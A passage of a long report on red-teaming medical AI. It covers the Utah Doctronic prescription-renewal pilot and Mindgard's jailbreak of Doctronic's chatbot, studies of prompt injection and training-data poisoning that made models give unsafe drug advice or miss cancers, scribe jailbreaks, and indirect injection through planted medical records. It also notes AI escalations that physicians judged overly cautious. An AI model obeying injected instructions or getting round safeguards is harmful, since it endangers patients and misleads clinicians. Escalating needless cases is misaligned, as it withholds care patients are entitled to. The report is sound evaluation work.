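Testing one model on all four parts of the audit costs about $33 to $42 in fees, and the code is public. A developer could run it after every update, but that would be internal testing with an adaptive method. The developer could also train its model to resist the six alterations, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. Their agent is limited to those six, so it searches more widely than a scripted suite but less freely than a person would.

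### What persistence does to a small failure rate

The developer's 300 clean passes supported a claim that the assistant fails less than about 1% of the time, but an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that chance is 9.6% after ten attempts, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100. A patient who tries three times an evening would reach 100 attempts in about five weeks. Lowering p to 0.1% would cut the patient's chance over those 100 attempts to 9.5%.

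Real attempts are not independent, partly because a model may respond to the same message in much the same way each time, so an attacker gains little by resending a failed one. Rewording it may not help much either if the model resists the underlying idea.

Weaknesses also cluster. If the assistant handles ten kinds of request equally often, never failing on nine of them and failing 10% of the time on the tenth, its average failure rate is 1%. A tester who picks one kind at random and tries it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of finding a failure, because they have probably picked a kind that never fails. A tester who tries each kind ten times has a 65% chance. A tester who identifies the weak kind and tries it 100 more times is almost certain to find a failure.

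An adaptive attacker also improves over successive rounds. In Pan and colleagues' exam test, o4-mini failed on 69% of questions within five rounds, but rarely in the first. If the risk had been independent and equal in every round, it would have been about 21% per round, and many of the failures would have come in the first. Instead, the attacking agent usually had to change its approach and combine alterations before it succeeded. Weaker models such as Llama 4 Scout often failed immediately, so the final failure rates understate how much harder o4-mini was to defeat.

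Other conditions reduce the attacker's chances. The developer can lock an account after repeated suspicious requests, and someone who plants text in a referral letter may get only one attempt. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the defined failure, is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers report how many attempts they made and whether they learned from each one.

### Degrees of independence

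Whether outsiders can search freely and report what they find depends on who pays them, who picks the scope, who sees the draft and who may publish. The usual arrangements look roughly like this, though contracts vary:

| Tester | Who pays | Who picks the scope | Who sees the draft | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Contracted red-teamers | Developer | Developer, sometimes with the testers | Developer | Usually the developer |
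| Government institute | Taxpayers | Institute, within the access it gets | Often the developer | Institute, within any agreement |
| Security firm testing uninvited | The firm | The firm | Anyone the firm chooses | The firm |
| Academics testing a public product | Universities and grant funders | Researchers | Journal reviewers, sometimes the developer | Researchers |

A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, but it may need the developer's permission to test an unreleased product. If the developer gives permission on the condition that it controls the scope or the report, the institute is doing commissioned testing. A security firm usually works under contract, but it becomes an independent tester when it examines a public product on its own initiative.

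A test can be just as independent when the developer sees a draft of the report. This review lets the developer correct factual mistakes and fix a dangerous flaw before it becomes public. Giving the developer a right to veto publication damages independence much more. Chang and colleagues point out that companies do not have to release the results of red-teaming they sponsor. If a developer commissions ten tests and publishes only the three that went well, the public will get a false impression even if all three reports are honest.

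Both academic studies are near the independent end of the scale. Pan and colleagues list European and British public research funding and declare no competing interests. They did depend on OpenAI technically, because its models ran most of their attacks and judged the open-ended answers, and other OpenAI models were among those tested. To check the grading, the researchers regraded answers with Claude models. The two sets of judges agreed closely on privacy and on HealthBench. On factual errors, the GPT-based judge matched physicians considerably better than the Claude-based one, so the researchers kept it. The exam results needed no judge model because each altered question had a fixed answer.

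Contracted testers share some of the developer's financial interest in good results if they hope for another contract, and they may accept a narrow scope without complaint. A government institute may soften its criticism to keep its access, or because ministers want the domestic AI industry to do well.

Independent testers have reasons to exaggerate. Academics find it easier to publish and publicise a dramatic failure than a product that passed. *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), from MCML, the Munich research centre behind much of Pan and colleagues' study, calls high scores on static medical exams "an illusion". That is too strong, because the models answered the ordinary questions correctly, and the researchers themselves rated half of the alterations that caused errors as unrealistic. Pan and colleagues also envisage their framework being used to test every model update, so they have a reputational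 stake in showing that older tests are inadequate.

A security firm that sells testing has a more direct interest, because a frightening report about a well-known medical product advertises its services. A transcript of a chatbot giving shocking advice brings the firm publicity even if no prescription could have reached a pharmacy. The report may still be accurate, and a developer who disputes it is no more neutral than the firm. Readers can judge the dispute better if the firm publishes its full transcripts and the number of attempts, and the developer shows which later safeguard would have stopped the harm.

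## What happened when outsiders tested the company behind Utah's prescription-renewal AI?

Doctronic, a New York company that runs a telehealth clinic and a free medical chatbot, began renewing prescriptions with AI in Utah in December 2025. The service works much like the invented renewal assistant. A few weeks later, the security firm Mindgard got Doctronic's public chatbot to give dangerous advice. Doctronic and the state replied that Mindgard had not tested the system that renews prescriptions.

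### The agreement with the state

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals renew a prescription. A 2024 law created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend such rules for a company trying out a product. The office, Utah's licensing division and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The text is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

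Under the agreement, a patient confirms her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if that prescription is newer than the one in the photo and has a different dose or schedule. The AI then asks about side effects, new illnesses, allergies, other medicines and recent lab tests. If it finds no problem, it can send the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may renew only drugs on an agreed list of about 190, which excludes controlled substances, and may not change the treatment.

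Physicians check less of the AI's work as the pilot goes on. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the fact. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described more advance review, with physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so if those are the categories, physicians would review at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

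The agreement's testing protocols list what Doctronic will measure, including how often the AI approves a request, physicians agree with it, and patients or pharmacists ask for a human. Monitoring software checks for emergencies and for advice that departs from medical guidelines, and a language model evaluates every conversation. The protocols set no minimum for agreement between the AI and physicians, and they include no adversarial testing by the company or anyone else. A cybersecurity clause requires Doctronic to keep up with emerging threats, but it mostly covers data leaks and server reliability. The office could have added a requirement later, because the agreement lets it prescribe further safeguards.

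Doctronic supported its proposal with a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan was in line with the clinician's in all but four (99.2%). Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI better in 36.1%. The proposal doesn't give the share in which the clinicians did better. The company's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. The results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

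These concordance figures come from a different task. Urgent-care clinicians diagnose what is wrong with a patient, while a renewal requires judging whether a drug the patient has already been prescribed is still right for them. Patients seeking a renewal also have more reason to hide a symptom than patients seeking a diagnosis.

### What Mindgard found

Mindgard is a London firm that grew out of Lancaster University and sells AI security testing. It examined Doctronic's public chatbot on its own initiative, so the testing was independent, but Mindgard stood to gain from a dramatic result.

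Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that in Mindgard's tests, the chatbot made false claims about vaccines, gave an opioid dose three times the usual one and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. SC Media reported that Mindgard also corrupted the summary note the system prepares for a clinician.

The corrupted note is more worrying than the drug advice, which got more press coverage, because a physician may rely on the note later. Most of the other effects ended with the session.

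Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that the system was among the easiest he had ever broken. Axios doesn't report how many attempts each result took or how often it recurred, so readers have only his word for how easy the system was to break.

Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. On 27 January, Mindgard told the company that the flaws were still there and it planned to go public. Two days later the ticket was closed again. In the statement Axios quoted, Pavelle welcomes responsible disclosure but doesn't mention the tickets. Perhaps nobody with the right expertise ever saw the messages, which would be less damning than indifference.

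Mindgard published in March. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, as it stood in April 2026, normally gives a company 90 days, which would have ended on 23 April. The policy lets Mindgard change the timetable at its discretion.

### Doctronic's replies

Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah version is "structurally different" from the chatbot Mindgard tested (MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*). It gets the name of the medication from the patient's records, can renew only drugs already prescribed and checks the dose against outside clinical databases. The chatbot can't alter the code that enforces the drug list. Pavelle told Axios that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled substances, whatever appears in a conversation or a note. He also said a licensed physician reviews every prescription the company issues nationwide.

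If those checks work as he describes, the most alarming of Mindgard's results was unsafe text that would not have led to an unsafe action. Someone might persuade the chatbot to endorse a triple dose of an opioid, but the drug list would block the prescription, just as the invented assistant's list would. The dose check should also catch an error like the invented 40 mg prescription.

Some evidence suggests that the Utah service is separate. Residents use a Doctronic website built for the renewal programme, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But two websites can share a model and most of its instructions. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that another version existed. A staging copy of the Utah service would have let Mindgard find out, and the agreement already required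 Doctronic to keep its test systems separate from its live ones.

The replies are less convincing about drugs that are on the list. Prescription records can show that someone prescribed a drug at a certain dose, but not that the drug is still safe for the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this, describing Surescripts as a record of what pharmacies dispensed, in which a drug may still look active after a doctor has stopped it. For anything more recent than the records, the system depends on what the patient tells the model and how the model interprets it.

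Pavelle conceded that "you never know" whether people will try to get improper doses of listed drugs, but he doubted that there was much of a black market for statins. He is probably right about statins, and leaving out controlled drugs removes the most obvious reason to attack the service. But the list also includes blood thinners. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that these can be dangerous for a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer. A patient could hide the ulcer's symptoms to avoid an appointment, and neither check would stop the renewal, because the drug would be on the list and the dose would match the records.

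Pavelle and Oskowitz also argued that Mindgard had found nothing new, because language models in general have this weakness. Garraghan agreed that the problem affects the whole industry. But if Doctronic knew about the weakness, the company had left it in a chatbot that it says tens of thousands of people use every day. The Utah agreement covers only prescription renewals and expressly excludes Doctronic's other services, so the product that Mindgard showed to be vulnerable is outside the pilot's oversight.

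The company also has defences on the model's side. Oskowitz described a "guardian", a second AI layer that monitors conversations and can intervene. If it was running on the public chatbot in January, it didn't prevent Mindgard's results. Pavelle told Axios that Doctronic's safety programmes include "ongoing adversarial testing", but Axios reports no details of the method or findings. The company's testers may have missed what Mindgard found, or found it and judged it tolerable in a chatbot that can't prescribe.

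### How the state responded

About three months after the service went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The company had analysed cases where its AI and its physicians disagreed and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The office acknowledged that an outside red-teaming report had found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage", but concluded that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users".

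That may be true, but typical users don't attack the system. The lack of serious incidents is also weak evidence about how the AI would perform alone, because a physician still authorised every prescription. The office told MedCity News that it had known about such risks before the pilot began and that independent red-teaming is valuable.

The medical licensing board objected to the pilot for other reasons, and worried mainly that the AI would renew drugs without the necessary clinical oversight. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) dates the letter to 20 April, but the Associated Press puts it in March. Smith told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news, although the agreement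 provides for Doctronic's performance results to go to the state medical board.

The state declined within a day. It argued that the pilot was already operating at the normal standard of care because physicians were reviewing every renewal. It also said that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase. The state invited the board to examine concordance and escalation figures, and did not mention Mindgard or adversarial testing in its reply.

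The state's argument relies on the physicians noticing when something is wrong, which is harder if they work mainly from the AI's own note. The state's letter doesn't describe what the reviewers see. Thomas Savage, a physician employed by Doctronic, told MedCity News that he and his colleagues closely review the outputs of every patient interaction. Those outputs could be full transcripts or only the summaries.

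On 6 May, the office proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth visit, and record the reason when they refuse. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it proposed that the AI ask a fixed set of questions about bleeding before renewing them, and that current lab results be on file. The lab requirement seems to conflict with the same memo's claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring.

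The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review had reported in January that Doctronic's malpractice insurance held the AI to the same standard as a physician. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. None of its proposals concerns adversarial testing. The fixed questions about bleeding would help if a patient forgot to mention a symptom, but not if she lied when the AI asked.

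### The first five months of data

In May, the state released results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as confirmatory lab results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations "overly cautious". Overall, the AI and the reviewing physician agreed in about 85% of cases.

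Doctronic also reports that at least one physician approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. Nobody gave a second opinion on renewals the first physician had approved, so this method could only raise the figure. The second physicians agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. That suggests many of the disputes were close calls, though the first and second physicians all worked for Doctronic.

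All these figures measure whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If a patient concealed a symptom, or the note omitted one, the physician would probably approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. A system that was easy to deceive could therefore still have high concordance.

The data show that the AI tends towards caution with ordinary patients. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would save some patients an unnecessary wait, but it would also change the system that physicians had been reviewing, so the five-month figures would no longer describe it. It would also mean fewer escalations, and escalation is one of the few safeguards that might catch a patient whose account doesn't make sense.

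Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the next phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

### Legion Health's thresholds

In a later agreement, with Legion Health, Utah did set a minimum for how often the AI must match physicians' decisions. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, the rate must be more than 98% for the first 250 requests and more than 99% for the next 1,000. Legion's AI renews psychiatric maintenance drugs, such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must pass the patient to a human if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

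The state has since approved shorter reviews. Nolla Health began a pilot in October 2026 in which AI prescribes acne treatments, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes its phases:

| Company | Reviewed before the prescription goes out | Reviewed afterwards | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals a month | No figure |
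| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random samples | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | About 500 patients | Less rigorous | None reported |

Legion's AI may disagree with physicians on at most four of the first 250 requests and nine of the next 1,000. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 4% would have less than a 3% chance of getting through the first 250. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would mean 22 or 23 disagreements in 250 recommendations, and even its 97% figure would mean seven or eight. The comparison is rough because the summary of Legion's terms doesn't define agreement. For example, Legion might not count a request for more lab results as a disagreement.

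A threshold of 98% may also be higher than physicians could reach. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If that rate is around 91%, a physician doing the AI's job would fail Legion's test, although reviewers may disagree less often about Legion's narrower range of drugs. A strict threshold also gives reviewers a reason to approve borderline cases if they work for the company under review, as Doctronic's do.

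Neither threshold measures resistance to deception. If one patient in 500 lies to get a renewal, there is a 61% chance that the first 250 requests include no such patient. If one appears and the lie works, the case will probably count towards the 98%. The state's summary mentions no unit tests, scripted attacks or outside red-teaming, though a short summary could leave them out.

Nolla's review is an even weaker statistical check, because if physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but that number, like Hippocratic AI's count of test calls, measures only how much testing was done.

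### The third-party review and the end of the term

The state's slides for the board also announce an independent third-party evaluation of the Doctronic pilot and list "third-party validation of reported data" among the pilot's improvements. Such validation can check whether Doctronic counted its cases correctly and whether other physicians would have made the same decisions. That would reduce the concern about employees grading their own company's product. But unless the evaluator also tries to mislead the system, the evaluation won't answer the question Mindgard raised. No results from it appear to be public as of early November 2026.

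In October 2026 the state expanded outside evaluation in its programme by signing agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report their findings, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). It also approved three more pilots. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), one of these, from August AI, renews prescriptions much as Doctronic does, with physicians reviewing each renewal at first. The two health systems have clinicians and patient records that Mindgard lacked, but neither source mentions adversarial testing among their tasks.

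Doctronic's 12-month agreement with the state was due to end on 24 October. The company could request one extension of up to a year, but had to do so at least 30 days before that date. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October, but the public record doesn't show clearly whether the company requested or received an extension. Once the agreement ends, Doctronic has 30 days to give the state a written report on any harm to users, legal action and complaints. The agreement doesn't require the report to cover attempts to manipulate the system.

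Mindgard's work shows that Doctronic's public chatbot was vulnerable in January 2026 and that the company's support process failed to deal with two warnings, but not that anyone could have obtained a dangerous prescription in Utah. Doctronic's account of its safeguards there is plausible and partly backed by the agreement, but no outsider has published a test of it. Nor has anyone published a test of whether a physician reviewing Utah renewals would notice a corrupted note. Until someone runs that test with invented patients, the 91% agreement rate can't show how well the physicians protect against deception.

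## Does internal testing catch prompt injection and jailbreaks before release?

Internal testing does not always catch prompt injection and jailbreaks before release. Outsiders have found both kinds of flaw in clinical products already in use. The success rate of internal testing is unknown because developers have little reason to publish flaws they fixed before launch. The evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from tests of general-purpose models rather than clinical products.

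### What a direct comparison would need

To determine whether internal testing catches prompt injection and jailbreaks before release, an internal team and an independent team would both have to test the same version of a product and disclose what they found. No such comparison of a clinical tool appears to be public.

The comparison depends heavily on which version each team tests. Suppose the renewal assistant's developers find 20 flaws and repair them before launch. Outsiders who test the released product can find only the flaws the developers missed or chose to leave, so their results won't include those 20. A fair comparison would give both teams a staging copy of the assistant from before any repairs, with invented patients and no way to send out real prescriptions.

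The developer's staff would give their dated list of findings to a third party before the outside testers started. For each flaw, they would record whether they planned to repair it, accept it or contain it with another safeguard. Both teams would use the same definition of harm, get the same amount of time and log every attempt. Clinicians would then decide which entries described the same flaw and how badly each flaw could hurt a patient, without knowing which team had found what.

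If the staff find 20 flaws and the outsiders find 15, including 10 that the staff also found, the staff caught 67% of what the outsiders found. If the two teams searched independently, 67% is also a fair estimate of the share of all flaws that the staff caught, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so about five would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method tends to overestimate the staff's share, because both teams will find the easy flaws. The count also gives minor and serious flaws the same weight, so it would have to be reported with the clinicians' severity ratings.

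### Attacks on the models underneath

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often prompt injection changed the medical advice of three small commercial models. It used 12 scenarios, each with a treatment the model shouldn't recommend, such as an opioid for a cough or thalidomide for a pregnant woman with nausea. Each model went through each scenario three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 216 simulated dialogues.

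Each dialogue had six turns. In the attacked dialogues, the researchers' software added instructions to the patient's message at the third turn. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn, and they checked again at the sixth, after the patient had asked about safety.

| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
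|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Overall, 102 of the 108 attacks succeeded (94.4%). Without an attack, the models gave the unsafe advice at turn 4 in only 4 of 108 dialogues (3.7%), so the injections caused nearly all of the failures. A developer who internally tested the same 12 scenarios with only cooperative patients would have seen a failure rate close to 3.7% and could have missed the vulnerability.

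Some attacks aimed at more dangerous advice than others. Five of the 12 scenarios promoted red ginseng, a herbal supplement, and all 45 of those attacks worked. Of the other 63 attacks, 57 (90%) worked. For the extremely high-harm scenarios, Lee and colleagues report 33 successes in 36 attacks (91.7%), but their list has five such scenarios, which would mean 45 attacks. They seem to have swapped this result with the one for the high-harm scenarios. The failed attacks they describe fit 42 of 45 (93.3%) for extremely high harm and 33 of 36 for high harm, which hardly changes the finding.

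In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, this time with the injection in the patient's first message. The injection succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the models recommended thalidomide in the five runs without an attack. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, because an attack that worked only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five. But the results show that the weakness was not limited to small, cheap models.

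The researchers simulated the attack's route with software that altered messages on their way to the model, as a malicious browser extension might. They did not test whether anyone could get such an extension onto a patient's device. An attacker with that much control over a patient's browser might be able to change the reply on her screen without manipulating the model. Injection would be more useful to the attacker in a product like the renewal assistant, where the model's output also goes into a record or to a pharmacy.

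Lee and colleagues also tested models rather than deployed products. Their setup had no drug list or physician to check the model's answer before it reached the patient, and they acknowledge the lack of clinician oversight. The results also can't show that internal testing missed the weakness, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have known about it when they released the models. A company that builds a clinical product on such a model can't assume that the supplier has dealt with prompt injection, so it has to test for it itself.

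### Older experiments and what they say about tests

In an earlier study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of attack on medical images. They showed four models images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. They made 594 attacks that instructed the models to overlook the cancer. Some of the instructions were placed in the image itself and were too faint or small for a person to notice easily.

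| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

All four models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date. Even without an attack, the models missed many cancers that the researchers had chosen because they were easy to see, and no hospital should have relied on them for this task.

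The researchers tried to defend the models with an instruction to behave ethically, a second copy of the model as a supervisor, and both together. None of these defences worked for three of the models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. A developer who had tested the instruction only on that model would have had good evidence that it helped, but would have lost the benefit by switching to GPT-4o.

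Newer models were not necessarily better at resisting attacks in tests by Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), reported in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. The researchers gave models real patient notes together with malicious instructions. GPT-4o's rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 1% to 61%, and its rate of recommending vaccines fell from 88% to 6%. GPT-4o was no more robust than the older GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 was easier to attack than Llama 2.

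Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples used to train a model. Poisoning is a different attack from prompt injection, but the results show that a developer who buys a model and checks only its exam score can miss a serious danger. GPT-4o scored 80.2% on MedQA, an exam-style question set, after training on poisoned drug advice, and 80.8% after training on clean advice. Yet poisoning raised the rate of dangerous drug combinations from 0.5% to 60%.

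*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which describes attacks on a healthcare agent, used purpose-built attacks because general collections may miss output that breaks no policy but is clinically dangerous, such as "Patient takes 40 mg daily." *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of 9,697 medical prompt-injection cases, notes that a plain attack success rate counts a change of format the same as serious clinical harm. If a developer's test suite counts an answer in rhyme and a false dose as one failure each, fixing only the rhymes will look like progress on safety.

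### Flaws in deployed scribes

Tests of products that clinicians already use provide more direct evidence. Mindgard, the firm that broke Doctronic's public chatbot, also jailbroke Heidi, an Australian scribe that about 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff use in New Zealand's emergency departments. Mindgard did it by typing alone, according to Green's *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*. The scribe rewrote its own system prompt, then offered diagnoses, a recipe for methamphetamine and a guide for a doctor on stealing a patient's identity.

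Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, said the company had already found the problem and identified fixes before Mindgard contacted it. If he is right, Heidi's internal testing found the flaw, and the public would never have learned this if Mindgard had not published. But Heidi was already in use when Mindgard exploited the flaw, so the company had either missed it before release or introduced it with a later update.

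It is also unclear from his statement whether Heidi found the flaw before Mindgard's test or between the test and Mindgard's message. In the second case, somebody may have noticed a strange session in the logs. A dated internal ticket would show when Heidi found the flaw, but Green reports none.

Welsh also called the jailbreak a known property of language models and said it could do nothing to users. Health New Zealand's Sonny Taite agreed that the problem was minor, and said it had stayed within the test session and had not affected patient information. They have a point about the bomb advice, since a doctor who jailbreaks her own scribe gets text she could probably have found elsewhere. Mindgard's Jim Nightingale worries more about the diagnoses. He argues that doctors may trust a tool their hospital has approved and start asking it for medical opinions without noticing that they are going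 beyond its intended use. His argument is less convincing if, as Welsh says, a user had to manipulate the tool deliberately over several steps to get a diagnosis, because a doctor who did that would know she was misusing it.

That defence fails when the attacker is someone else. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes an indirect prompt injection attack on another scribe, which documents visits for more than two million patients a week. According to the security firm, instructions planted in a medical record could have made the scribe expose its developer's passwords and two weeks of conversations between doctors and patients. The clinician would only have had to import the record, as clinicians do every day. HiddenLayer says its researchers found this within two hours in autumn 2025.

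The flaw lay partly outside the model, in software that produced documents and accepted the model's text without checking it. The model and the document software might each have passed their own tests, since the danger came from connecting them. But HiddenLayer, which reported the flaw, sells protection against such attacks. It doesn't name the product or report any reply from the developer, so outsiders can't check the account or find out whether the developer's tests ever included a hostile record.

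### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

Ordinary clinical failures can also show how well internal testing works. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Between 9 and 11 January, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York tested how urgently it told patients to seek care, without using prompt injection or jailbreaks. They ran the study because independent evidence about the product's advice was lacking, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

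In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 case descriptions written by clinicians. Each had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. In 51.6% of its responses to emergency cases, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

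News coverage reported that ChatGPT Health missed half of emergencies, but that figure comes from 64 responses about only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). ChatGPT Health chose too low a level of urgency in 33 of those responses, 28 of them about asthma. It never chose too low a level in another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta.

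OpenAI disputed the method. Spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real performance. According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions, that only a limited number of users had access, and that it was still improving safety before a wider release.

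A replication on other models partly supports OpenAI. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 cases on six models, though not on ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. On the four descriptions behind the 51.6% figure, the models chose too low a level this often:

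| Patient's message | Form of answer | Urgency too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

All the free-text errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as the 24-to-48-hour level. This could be a dangerous mistake or just an artifact of the scale, depending on how sick the patient is. The measured rate clearly depends on the format, as OpenAI suggested. But across all 60 cases, the models were least accurate (78.7%) in the format closest to real use, which combined natural wording with free-text answers. They were 81.8% accurate in the original format and 84.4% accurate with natural wording and a letter for an answer.

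The replication also used single messages, so it could not test OpenAI's claim about longer conversations. In 60% of the free-text answers on the emergency cases, the model made its advice depend on something it asked the patient to check or report. After a second message, it might have recommended the emergency department in some of those cases.

Results also depend on the choice of cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used respiratory questions and found that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 4.7% of 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, respectively. The study tested newer, general-purpose chatbots, so the lower rates don't show that OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Health.

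ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user describes suicidal thoughts, but in the Mount Sinai study it did so for only 4 of 14 case descriptions. For one 27-year-old patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses, but in none after Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results to the description. The answer format was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference.

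A developer could catch this with a pair of synthetic cases, one with the laboratory results and one without. Either OpenAI's staff never ran such a pair, or they saw the result and released the product to its first users anyway. Neither possibility is strong evidence of how well the company tests for prompt injection, which may be a different team's job. Still, if a failure caused by a simple variation in an ordinary case reached users, a developer shouldn't be too confident of having caught the failures that an attacker is searching for.

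### Defences that failed under adaptive attack

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from outside medicine. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The designers' and attackers' results are both public in each case.

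The designers had tested their defences against fixed lists of attacks or fairly weak automated ones. The renewal assistant's clean record on 300 scripted attacks is the same kind of evidence, and stronger attacks could end that record just as quickly. Pan and colleagues' audit found a similar pattern with altered medical questions. However, research defences aren't whole products, and a real attacker may not have these researchers' resources.

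Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences they broke came from outside their own organisations, but they had the skills to break their employers' products too. The results therefore mainly support using adaptive attacks, whoever carries them out. Independent testing has a separate benefit, because a developer's staff may stop searching once the product looks ready, and the developer may not disclose what they found.

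### Why published failures can mislead

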